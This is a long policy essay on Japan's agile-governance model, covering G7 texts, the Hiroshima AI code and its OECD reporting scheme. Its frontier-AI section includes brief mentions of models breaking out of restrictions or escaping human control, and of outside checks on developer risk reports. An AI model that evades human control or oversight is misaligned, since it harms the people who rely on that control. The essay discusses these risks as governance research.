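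The task force presented its *Governance Principles for a Society Based on Cyber-Physical Systems* at the Shibukawa summit. Its members were experts and industry representatives from G7 countries who took part as individuals, so they could not commit their governments.

The task force's main concern was "architectural power", the power that people exercise by designing physical or digital surroundings. A bank that writes a lending algorithm has such power over applicants, who may be unable to avoid similar systems elsewhere. The task force wanted to apply the rule of law to this power whether a government or a company holds it. It asked for the following:

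- Organisations that build or run these systems should follow fair procedures, assess the effects and keep the systems up to date, using data and feedback from the people concerned.
- Experts and digital tools should help the public take part.
- Regulators should be adaptive and try to anticipate change, in line with the OECD's 2021 recommendation.
- An assurance framework, including reliable certification, should cover the parts of a system and those responsible for them. The task force also wanted discussion of how to check the way systems interact.
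- Governments should explore effective sanctions, and liability rules that take into account how unpredictable and uncontrollable a system is.
- People whom a system significantly affects should have access to a legal remedy if its designers exclude them from the process.

In its explanatory notes, the task force listed two options that METI had proposed, strict civil liability and deferred prosecution agreements. Another option was to keep fault-based liability but make the company prove that it was not at fault. This would ease the evidence problem that Tatsuhiko Inatani described, because a victim would no longer need to prove negligence with data that only the company holds.

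The task force's principle on remedies goes further than METI's proposals to strengthen the public's position, which did not guarantee anyone a place in the discussions. Under the principle, borrowers' representatives could seek a remedy if a bank excluded them from decisions about its algorithm. The value of this would depend on the remedy, since the task force's examples include complaints to the company itself as well as neutral mediation.

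METI's outer cycle is less visible. The task force wanted people to update laws, standards and code with the relevant groups taking part, but it did not include a step for deciding whether the goals are still right. In December, a Study Group member had said that every body involved in governance must practise both cycles, using the nickname "spinning snail" for METI's diagram, but the principles do not include the diagram.

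### What the ministers wrote

The G7 ministers adopted their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) two days after the summit, and two of its 59 paragraphs deal with agile governance. The ministers acknowledged the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". They said these should put the rule of law, due process, democracy and respect for human rights into practice while making use of innovation.

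| What the task force asked for | What the ministers wrote |
|---|---|
| More agile and distributed governance | They acknowledged the need for it |
| Due process for companies as well as governments | They listed due process as a principle but did not apply it to companies |
| Assurance for systems | They left it out of the passage on agile governance but mentioned "assurance techniques" for AI |
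| Effective sanctions and tailored liability | Nothing |
| Legal remedies for people left out of the design process | Nothing |

The ministers therefore kept the general aim and left out the proposals that would have given people rights against companies or exposed companies to penalties. They did recognise "the need to consider the suggestions by stakeholders" in related G7 work. A government could cite this sentence to reopen discussion of liability, but no government had to do so.

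The ministers were also cautious about working together. In these two paragraphs, they "acknowledge" three things without endorsing any of them, including the need for a "possible common approach" based on the task force's input. This implies that they might develop one, but they set no deadline and gave nobody the task.

They used firmer language on other subjects. On "data free flow with trust", Japan's phrase for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security, they endorsed a new international body and hoped to launch it within months. They attached an annex on this subject and four others on future communications networks, secure infrastructure, the open internet and tools for trustworthy AI, but none on agile governance.

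In the AI section of the declaration, the ministers wanted AI policies to be "risk-based and forward-looking" and suited to the context in which people use the technology. The section does not use the word "agile". The ministers accepted that approaches could differ between G7 members and supported both regulatory and non-regulatory tools. At the time, the European Union was negotiating a binding AI act while Japan relied on guidelines, and both could accept this wording.

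"Risk-based" regulation is compatible with METI's model, which also has stricter rules for greater dangers. But the term does not cover how to review the rules, who should take part or what a company must explain. If a government classified AI uses by risk, wrote detailed rules for each class and left them unchanged for years, its regulation would be risk-based but would not be agile governance as METI described it.

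### METI's account and the leaders' communiqué

METI described the result more positively. In *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023), the ministry reported that participants had agreed on "innovation friendly governance", which it also called the "five principles of agile governance". It listed these as the rule of law, appropriate procedures, democracy, respect for human rights and making use of opportunities for innovation.

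All five principles appear in the ministers' sentence, but not as principles of agile governance. The ministers listed four principles that any legal framework in a democracy should respect, and added that frameworks should make use of innovation. They did not use the phrase "five principles" or "innovation friendly governance". METI also reported that the ministers had agreed, although they wrote "acknowledge".

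METI's press release is poor evidence that the other six G7 governments had accepted its model. A reader who saw only the release would think that the G7 had adopted principles specific to that model. None of the five principles is specific to it, and the list omits the features that are, such as the review of goals and the liability reforms. A short press release has to simplify, though, and the ministers were interested in agile governance.

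The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later. The digital paragraphs of their communiqué do not use the word "agile" or mention the task force. The leaders observed that international governance had "not necessarily kept pace" with new digital technologies. They wanted the rules for the digital economy to "continue to be updated" in a way that respects their shared democratic values. The diagnosis resembles METI's, but under this wording the values guide the updating and are not themselves subject to review.

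The leaders did adopt other results from Takasaki. They welcomed the ministers' action plan on AI tools and endorsed both the annex on cross-border data and the proposed body. They also told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI, including copyright, disinformation and transparency.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed two results of this process, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI (G7, 2023). The code has 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, securing models, publicly reporting what the models can do and labelling AI-generated content. The leaders also told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year and to consult companies, academics and civil society, including those outside the G7.

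The code shares several features with METI's model. It sets out what developers should achieve, leaves much of the method to them, and calls for them to explain their work publicly. The leaders also promised to review and update it as necessary. But unlike METI's 2020 design, the code is not backed by law, so developers can choose whether to follow it.

These similarities do not show that METI's model shaped the code. Voluntary commitments and public reports were already common in technology policy, and the US government had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. The code also builds on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which are older than METI's reports. Japan's presidency clearly mattered, since Japan initiated the process, but it could have promoted a voluntary code without a theory of agile governance.

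In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed in the Trento Declaration to monitoring how organisations applied the code, according to Brookings, a US think tank. They asked the OECD to design a way to do this. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the aim as monitoring "voluntary application" by organisations "choosing to implement" the code. G7 leaders repeated their support that June in Apulia. The OECD tested a reporting form that summer, launched it in February 2025, and released a second version in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris.

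The follow-up therefore concerned how companies report on a voluntary code, not the "possible common approach" to agile governance. Japan also formed a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. This Friends Group announced an action plan in Tokyo on 16 March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP, a US-based AI policy campaign group, was one of ten organisations that joined a related partners' community in October 2025.

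### How companies report

A participating organisation fills in the OECD's form, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the organisation must attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge and must report at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the form is complete but do not verify the answers. In its press release for the second version, however, the OECD (2026) only invites organisations to update their reports each year.

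This is close to METI's "comply and explain", but it has no statutory goal and no check beyond the company's own. METI wanted outside audits for important matters, and advanced AI would likely qualify. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the OECD does not treat participation as an endorsement or certification. That is sensible, because a certificate based only on unverified statements could mislead customers.

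Participation has been modest. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested the first version, and the OECD initially published 19 reports, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total reached 25 by the end of 2025 and was still 25 on 4 May 2026, perhaps because organisations were waiting for the new form. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* then counted 31 reports between June and September 2026.

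More organisations have promised to report than have done so. The OECD (2026) listed 55 that had pledged to use the second version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google had pledged to take part in the first round but were not on this list. This does not mean they withdrew, because they could still have reported without a new pledge. The list also included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, so the scheme had spread beyond the developers of advanced AI for whom the G7 wrote the code.

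The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework and identifies five audiences for their reports. For international bodies such as the OECD, the companies' motives for reporting included visibility and alignment with international practice. These are real incentives, but they favour companies with something good to report, because a company that has skipped an important safety test would gain little welcome visibility by disclosing it.

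### What the reports reveal

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of the first round and how to improve it. In its list of submissions, Amazon's report has 23 pages, Hitachi's has 18, and the one from Abeja, a medium-sized Japanese AI company, has 10.

Whether an outsider can compare or check the answers matters more than their length. In a summary of research on the scheme, UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes that most reports were general and gave few numbers, and that the reports were hard to compare because respondents could answer in different ways. Of the people working on AI whom the research covered, only about half knew of the scheme, and not in depth. The recommendations included more structured questions, better incentives and more information about auditing, so that readers could tell what a company does from what it intends to do.

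METI had hoped that asking companies to explain themselves would discourage formal compliance. The first round suggests that explanations can also become a formality when nobody checks them and companies choose how much detail to give.

The second version dealt with some of these problems. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. It asks developers, providers and users of AI different questions and covers AI agents. The OECD made these changes to the form about 16 months after the launch, which is reasonably quick for an international organisation, but the code still had the same 11 actions. In METI's terms, the OECD had completed an inner cycle, but the outer cycle that the leaders had promised had not yet produced a revised code.

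The new questions have produced more useful information. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of these describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. One very small company does this by asking what each tool "could do without human action".

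These figures show what organisations choose to report. The 18 that did not describe an assessment of the whole system may still carry one out, and the eight that did may do it badly. All 31 volunteered, so they probably take more care than organisations that did not take part. But a customer or official can now see which organisations gave no specific answer about agents and ask them why, which was harder with the first form.

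The reports are much less useful for comparing results, which Sabel and Zeitlin's experimentalist governance requires. They mainly show whether organisations have a given practice. For example, a reader may learn that two developers test their agents, but not whose agents cause fewer serious failures.

Supporters present voluntary reporting as a way to learn quickly. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) covers a February event in New Delhi that the OECD hosted with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and others. It credits voluntary frameworks with "faster learning cycles", which is close to METI's vocabulary. The OECD could change its reporting form without waiting for the G7 legislatures, but governments learn less from a scheme that organisations can ignore, because those with the worst practices are the least likely to report.

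Binding law may also make voluntary reporting easier. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, written by two people from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compares the second version with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It finds that 80 per cent of the questions refer to matters covered by the EU rules, and that 58 per cent of those questions, or about 46 per cent of the total, align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that has gathered evidence for EU regulators can therefore reuse much of it.

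The voluntary scheme is still useful because its reports are public, while much of what companies tell EU regulators is not. It may be best for a regulator to require and check the evidence, and for companies to publish as much of it as they safely can. That would be closer to METI's original design than the Hiroshima code alone is.

### What a host can achieve

A host government can choose the subjects, chair the discussion and supply the first draft. At Takasaki, METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, proposed innovation-friendly governance as one of four discussion points on emerging technologies. The ministers had only two days to meet after receiving the task force's principles, so officials had presumably agreed most of the wording beforehand. Other governments have little reason to oppose a sentence that requires nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they wanted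 to adopt the policy.

Japan promoted data free flow with trust at the same meetings as agile governance, and both began as non-binding wording in the G20 texts of 2019. Britain produced a G7 roadmap for data free flow with trust in 2021, Germany produced an action plan in 2022, and in 2023 ministers endorsed a body to carry it out. The two paragraphs on agile governance cite no similar work by earlier G7 hosts.

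One likely reason is that cross-border data flows require countries to cooperate. Japan needs Germany's help to move data safely between the two countries, but it can introduce goal-based laws or strict liability on its own. Other governments may be interested in the results, but they have less need to negotiate a common approach. Accidents involving systems that operate in several countries would be a stronger reason to cooperate, and the task force called for frameworks that work together across borders.

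The Hiroshima process also lasted because the OECD had staff to run the reporting scheme, and because it gave Italy and France something to announce during their presidencies. Many French organisations, including Capgemini, Criteo and Mistral AI, pledged to report in 2026, which suggests that a host can also bring in companies from its own country. The achievement is modest, but the process produced a form, a deadline and public reports, while the passage on agile governance from Takasaki produced none of these.

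Non-binding wording can influence later law if it is specific enough for legislators to use. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's non-binding definition. An acknowledged need for agile frameworks gives legislators little to use. The ministers left out the task force's more specific proposal to make companies prove that they were not at fault. Japan was poorly placed to press for that proposal because it had not enacted METI's liability reforms itself and had no results to show the other governments.

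## Does the model suit frontier AI?

METI mostly had lending software, self-driving cars and construction machines in mind when it designed agile governance. Applying the model to frontier AI relies on four assumptions: reviews can keep up with the technology, society can withstand the failures it learns from, companies will assess their own systems honestly, and a government can reach the companies it wants to govern.

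### How much changes between reviews

Ministries can revise guidelines faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and Japan now updates its AI Guidelines for Business about once a year. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast AI models improve.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR pays specialists to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long the specialists take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much sooner than people.

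The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, showed that the exponential growth had continued.

If an ability doubles every *d* months and reviews come every *T* months, it grows between reviews by a factor of

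2^(*T*/*d*)

With *d* = 4 and *T* = 12, this is 2³, or eightfold. If the best models could handle two-hour tasks when officials finished one version of the guidelines, those available a year later could handle 16-hour tasks. The table also shows the growth under METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months.

| Time between reviews | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
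|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| **12 months** (the latest two versions of the guidelines) | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| **18 months** (from Japan's AI act to the outline of binding duties) | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| **27 months** (the longest gap between versions of the guidelines) | 108 times | 14.5 times |

Other estimates support the four-month figure. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, which implies a doubling every 3.6 months, though it forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whichever assumptions were used. Varying a four-month doubling time by 10 per cent gives yearly growth of between 6.6 and 10 times. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one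 kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affects every model equally cancels out when an analyst compares this year's models with last year's.

Guidelines are also partly out of date when they appear. The ministries took about five and a half months to produce version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business. If they publish the next version a year later, companies will by then be using guidelines based on evidence up to 17.5 months old. On METR's trend, models improve about 21-fold in that time. Both figures are upper limits, since officials can add new evidence late in the process.

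The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. METR itself warns that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier work.

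Naam's objection is a good reason not to treat eightfold growth in task length as eightfold growth in usefulness or danger. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, one of the dangers that Japan's proposed AI bill covers. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked, so hacking resembles METR's tasks more closely than most office work does.

A defender of agile governance can also answer that much of a well-written guideline does not age this fast. A goal such as "do not help people attack hospitals' computers" is as valid for a model with a 16-hour horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Advice on how to test a model and which safeguards to use does go out of date, but a developer can change its tests and safeguards without waiting for a ministry. A statute that listed the approved tests would be worse than a guideline. METI's original combination of a lasting goal in law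 and methods that companies keep updating therefore suits fast-moving AI fairly well. Japan's AI policy until late 2026 suited it less well because it had the guidelines but no binding goal.

Officials can also start a review when something important happens instead of waiting for a date. Japan did this in June 2026, publishing a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan early because of models such as Claude Mythos. But such a trigger requires a measurement that still works for the newest models. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came more than six months later, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A government that had promised to review its rules when models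 reached 32 hours could not have reliably known when that happened.

Governance by innovation might help officials keep up. In the 2022 report, METI wrote that people would need AI to judge whether other AI was making appropriate decisions. METR's latest results suggest that AI will not help much with designing tests yet. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI can help run and score tests faster once people have designed them, but officials still need people who can work out what to test.

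### Harms that people can and cannot learn from

METI's advice that societies should "tolerate failures, and keep learning" makes sense when people can notice a failure, find its cause and fix it before it does much damage. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 500 loan applicants a month, and the bank takes three months to notice and correct the fault. By then it has wrongly refused 1,500 applicants, but it can reverse most of those decisions. Requiring the bank to prove its software perfect before using it would probably harm applicants more, because they would wait longer for a faster and possibly fairer service.

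If a model helps someone make and release a dangerous virus, the developer can study what went wrong and change the model to prevent a second outbreak, but nobody can reverse the deaths from the first. Learning from failure also requires institutions that survive the failure, and they might not if an AI system escapes human control.

Whether a failure is reversible also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every customer within hours or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove safeguards. METI's advice therefore suits models kept on the developer's computers better than downloadable ones, even when their abilities are the same.

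METI's argument for tolerating failures rests partly on the difficulty of predicting risks. Engineers traditionally define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and for a simple machine they can analyse the risks at the design stage. METI expected this to be impossible for AI systems and for networks of connected systems, so people would have to keep redefining and managing the risks for as long as they used the system. Frontier AI does present this difficulty, since developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. But the same uncertainty supports more caution before release, because a developer that cannot predict what a model will do cannot be confident that the first failure will be small.

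History gives some support to METI's side. The 2022 report notes that a petrol car appeared in Germany in 1886, but the country did not pass a motor traffic law until 1909. Similarly, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and aviation law followed in the 1920s. Societies learned from many accidents in those years. But each car or plane could harm only the people near it, and there were few at first. A new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, and all of them use a system with the same faults.

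People can learn about catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Airlines study near misses, and AI developers can study failed attacks, tests in which a model broke out of its restrictions, and smaller accidents with similar causes. METI wanted companies to share reports of such incidents, which is probably the best way to apply its idea of learning to frontier AI. But this depends on companies reporting near misses, and a voluntary scheme won't cover companies that are unwilling to.

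Delaying a powerful model can also do harm. A model that can find flaws in software can help a hospital repair them before an attacker exploits them, so withholding it for a year leaves the hospital exposed during that time. Tolerating failure is the wrong principle for irreversible harms, but that does not mean the government should delay every powerful model.

### METI's exception for nuclear plants

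The 2022 report allows for dangers of this kind in one sentence, where METI wrote that regulations may provide detailed rules in some cases "with extremely high risk of accidents such as nuclear power plants". Does frontier AI belong in this category?

METI's wording is slightly misleading, because serious nuclear accidents are rare. Detailed rules make sense for nuclear plants because an accident can do enormous and lasting damage. By that reasoning, detailed rules also seem to suit a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not one that drafts emails. Frontier models can do both, so the category is harder to apply to them than to a power station.

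The disagreement is mostly about probability. If the annual chance of an AI accident that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll averages 1,000 deaths a year, which would easily justify strict rules. If the chance is 1 in a million, the toll averages one death a year. Experience cannot settle the matter in time, because by the 3/*n* calculation it would take about 3,000 years without such an accident to rule out the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence. Decision-makers therefore have to rely on tests, arguments about how the technology works, and a judgement about how cautious to be.

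Nuclear regulation is also a poor model for detailed technical rules. Engineers have decades of experience with reactors and broadly agree on what keeps them safe, so a regulator can write detailed rules about cooling systems and emergency power. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to make a frontier model safe, and a detailed rule about training methods might require the wrong thing. This is an objection to such rules, but not to requiring a developer to report dangerous abilities, let outsiders test the model, protect it from theft and wait for permission before releasing it.

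METI left the decision about which risks need detailed rules to what it calls "governance of governance", with businesses helping to lead the discussion. For frontier AI, this would give developers a large part in deciding whether their own products are as dangerous as nuclear plants. They have relevant knowledge but also a great deal of money at stake.

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, an independent commission appointed by the Diet concluded that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator had contributed to the disaster. Japan then set up a more independent regulator outside METI. Its AI Safety Institute is not a regulator, but it belongs to a public body under METI, which also promotes the AI industry. If Japan treats frontier AI as an exception, the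 Fukushima accident is a strong argument for having a more independent body judge which models qualify.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Under agile governance, officials rely on companies to assess their own systems candidly. Anthropic's reports on how much AI is speeding up its research are an unusually well-documented test of this because METR checked them.

Faster AI research gives officials less time to respond. If the doubling time in the earlier calculation fell from four months to two, ability would grow 64-fold between annual reviews instead of eightfold. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.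 It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI doing research rather than, say, more computing power.

Anthropic chose this threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. In METI's terms, this was an outer cycle, but no law required Anthropic to involve outsiders in it.

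In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below double, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it found an overall figure above double plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

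In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR based its own estimate on a longer investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, without taking payment from the company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They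 guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

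Outsiders cannot judge how much METR's other evidence adds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing research secrets could speed up the progress that worries people. But the public then has to trust METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

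None of this shows that Anthropic lied. The difference between just under two and about two is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. It matters because the company's threshold was two, and a company that judges a close case alone can choose the wording that puts it on the side of the threshold it prefers. In November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

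A supporter of METI's model could treat this as a success. The public learned of the understatement about three months after the report, without any new law or court case. The outside checks also became more thorough during 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was small and badly framed. For October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. For the November investigation, METR had access to staff and internal data, and could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

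But all of these checks needed Anthropic's permission, and another developer could refuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but urged the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A public authority can deal with secrecy better than a published report can, because its staff can read confidential evidence and have a legal duty to protect it, as bank supervisors already do. Under Japan's 2025 act, officials could ask for such evidence but could not penalize a developer for refusing.

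### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Voluntary action has also worked quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

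No government could easily have acted this fast. Anthropic knew about the model's abilities before anyone else and could restrict it the same day. Japan's cabinet adopted a revised AI plan three months later, in July, and the government outlined its bill on binding duties in November. This is good evidence for METI's argument that companies know their own systems best, and that regulators respond later because they first have to learn about a danger.

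The restriction had reasonable grounds. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear. Nobody can measure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

Anthropic also decided when the period of caution should end. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It is unclear whether two months was enough for the selected organisations to repair their most important software. Anthropic had chosen those organisations as well as the safeguards, and a Japanese hospital or power company left off the list had no legal right to be considered.

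The case therefore shows that a developer can act responsibly at speed, but it does not show that other developers will. A competitor with an equally capable model could have released it to everyone in April without breaking any Japanese law specific to AI, and Anthropic's restraint would then have achieved much less. A binding duty to hold back such models would protect careful developers from this kind of competition, and the first developer to discover a danger could still act before officials did.

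### What Japan can require of foreign developers

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. Japan can regulate what foreign companies sell to people in Japan, but it has much less control over what they do before that.

| What Japan might want | What it can require | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Information about a model** | Reports from any company that offers the model to customers in Japan | Officials cannot search an office abroad without the other government's consent |
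| **Safety tests before release** | Proof of testing as a condition of sale in Japan | The developer can sell the model everywhere else |
| **Control of models that people can download** | Duties on companies that host or use them in Japan | Copies remain available abroad |
| **Limits on training or internal use** | Almost nothing directly | The work happens abroad, before any sale |

Japan has considerable power over sales because its market is large and wealthy. Apple and Google changed their terms there under the smartphone competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Tokyo, which makes it easier to serve an order and collect a fine. Japan could also require foreign developers to name a representative in the country, as it already does for some foreign telecommunications companies. Ministries can refuse to buy AI from a developer that won't explain how it tests its models.

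The ultimate penalty, shutting a developer out of the market, is harder to use. Japanese companies that had built products on the developer's AI model would immediately lose access to it, while their competitors abroad would keep it, so the developer may doubt that the government would carry out the threat. The threat would be more believable if officials could restrict only the dangerous functions, or only new customers.

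Some dangers do not depend on sales in Japan. A criminal abroad could attack a Japanese hospital using a model that is not offered in Japan. Developers also keep their most capable models for internal use, and METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic came partly from such models. A rule about sales does not cover these models until the developer sells them, and by then they may have sped up the development of their successors or escaped human control.

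The best argument for the voluntary and international side of Japan's approach is that the Hiroshima code can apply to a developer's conduct anywhere, including during training, because it does not rely on Japanese officials to enforce it. Japan could also accept the safety documents that developers already prepare under European and Californian law, and ask American and British institutes to share their test results. But Japan would then depend on the quality of other countries' rules. If the United States weakened its oversight, Japan could not replace that oversight with a voluntary code.

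Jurisdiction is therefore a reason not to rely on Japanese law alone, but that law could still be useful. Binding duties would give officials a claim to information about the models Japanese people use. They would also give Japan something to offer in negotiations, since a government with its own testers and legal powers is a more useful partner than one that only asks to see the results.

### Defenders of the model and supporters of licensing

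Hiroki Habuka, who led the drafting of METI's reports, defended Japan's approach in a February 2023 commentary for CSIS, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*. He wrote that Japan aims to make the most of AI's benefits rather than suppress it because of overestimated risks. He contrasted Japan's flexible, risk-based process, which involves many parties, with uniform duties or bans. He wrote this only three months after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of what he would recommend for the models of late 2026. His position also allows for more compulsion than "soft law" suggests, since he has long wanted to reform corporate penalties so that companies gain by disclosing what went wrong.

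In a related defence, Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that an organisation that uses an AI agent should have the final decision on actions such as changing a patient's record or moving money. Wang's reasons are that the organisation bears the consequences and that the developer, who may know the AI model best, does not know a particular hospital's procedures or a bank's contracts. Wang finds this approach in Japan's guidance, which is largely addressed to businesses that use AI. The paper comes from a company and recommends a particular system for approving and recording agents' actions, so it is not a neutral source.

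Even so, Wang accepts that strong control at the developer's end is justified for the most dangerous abilities. This suggests that agile governance can work well for the thousands of decisions about how to use a model, where mistakes are mostly local and the user can correct them. It works less well for the decision to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because no individual user can correct that mistake.

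Researchers who favour licensing focus on the decision to release. In *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues identify three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly to other people. They recommend safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers are doing, and ways to enforce compliance. One option is to require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one. Some of the paper's contributors worked for frontier developers, so the industry's critics were not the only supporters of such rules.

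Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for something similar. According to Wang, his June 2026 essay called for frontier models to be tested and audited, and for their release to be blocked or reversed if they did not meet safety standards. His support undermines the claim that frontier developers could not work under such rules. It does not prove that the rules would be good for the public, because an established developer may gain from rules that smaller competitors find expensive.

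Licensing has serious drawbacks. A regulator needs staff who understand models well enough to challenge the developer, and such people are scarce and expensive. If the tests are poor, a licence can give customers false confidence. High costs could protect the largest companies from competition. The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa had warned of that risk when lawmakers base rules on one company's information. Japan could license the supply of a model to Japanese customers, but not its training in California.

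In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues propose a way for binding rules to keep up with rapid change. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. They also recommend policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress is slow. For example, a legislature could decide in advance that any model able to break into well-protected networks without human help must undergo independent testing before release.

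Rules of this kind would largely avoid the problem of eightfold growth between annual reviews, because no new debate would be needed when a model reached the milestone. They are also closer to METI's original design than guidelines alone, since the goal would be binding and the developer could choose its safeguards. Someone would still have to measure whether the model had reached the milestone, and the dispute over 1.97 shows how much can depend on that measurement. Japan's proposed bill has the same difficulty. It would apply only to AI above a certain level of capability, so the people who set and measure that level would decide which developers have duties under it.

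## Does the model mainly justify non-binding rules?

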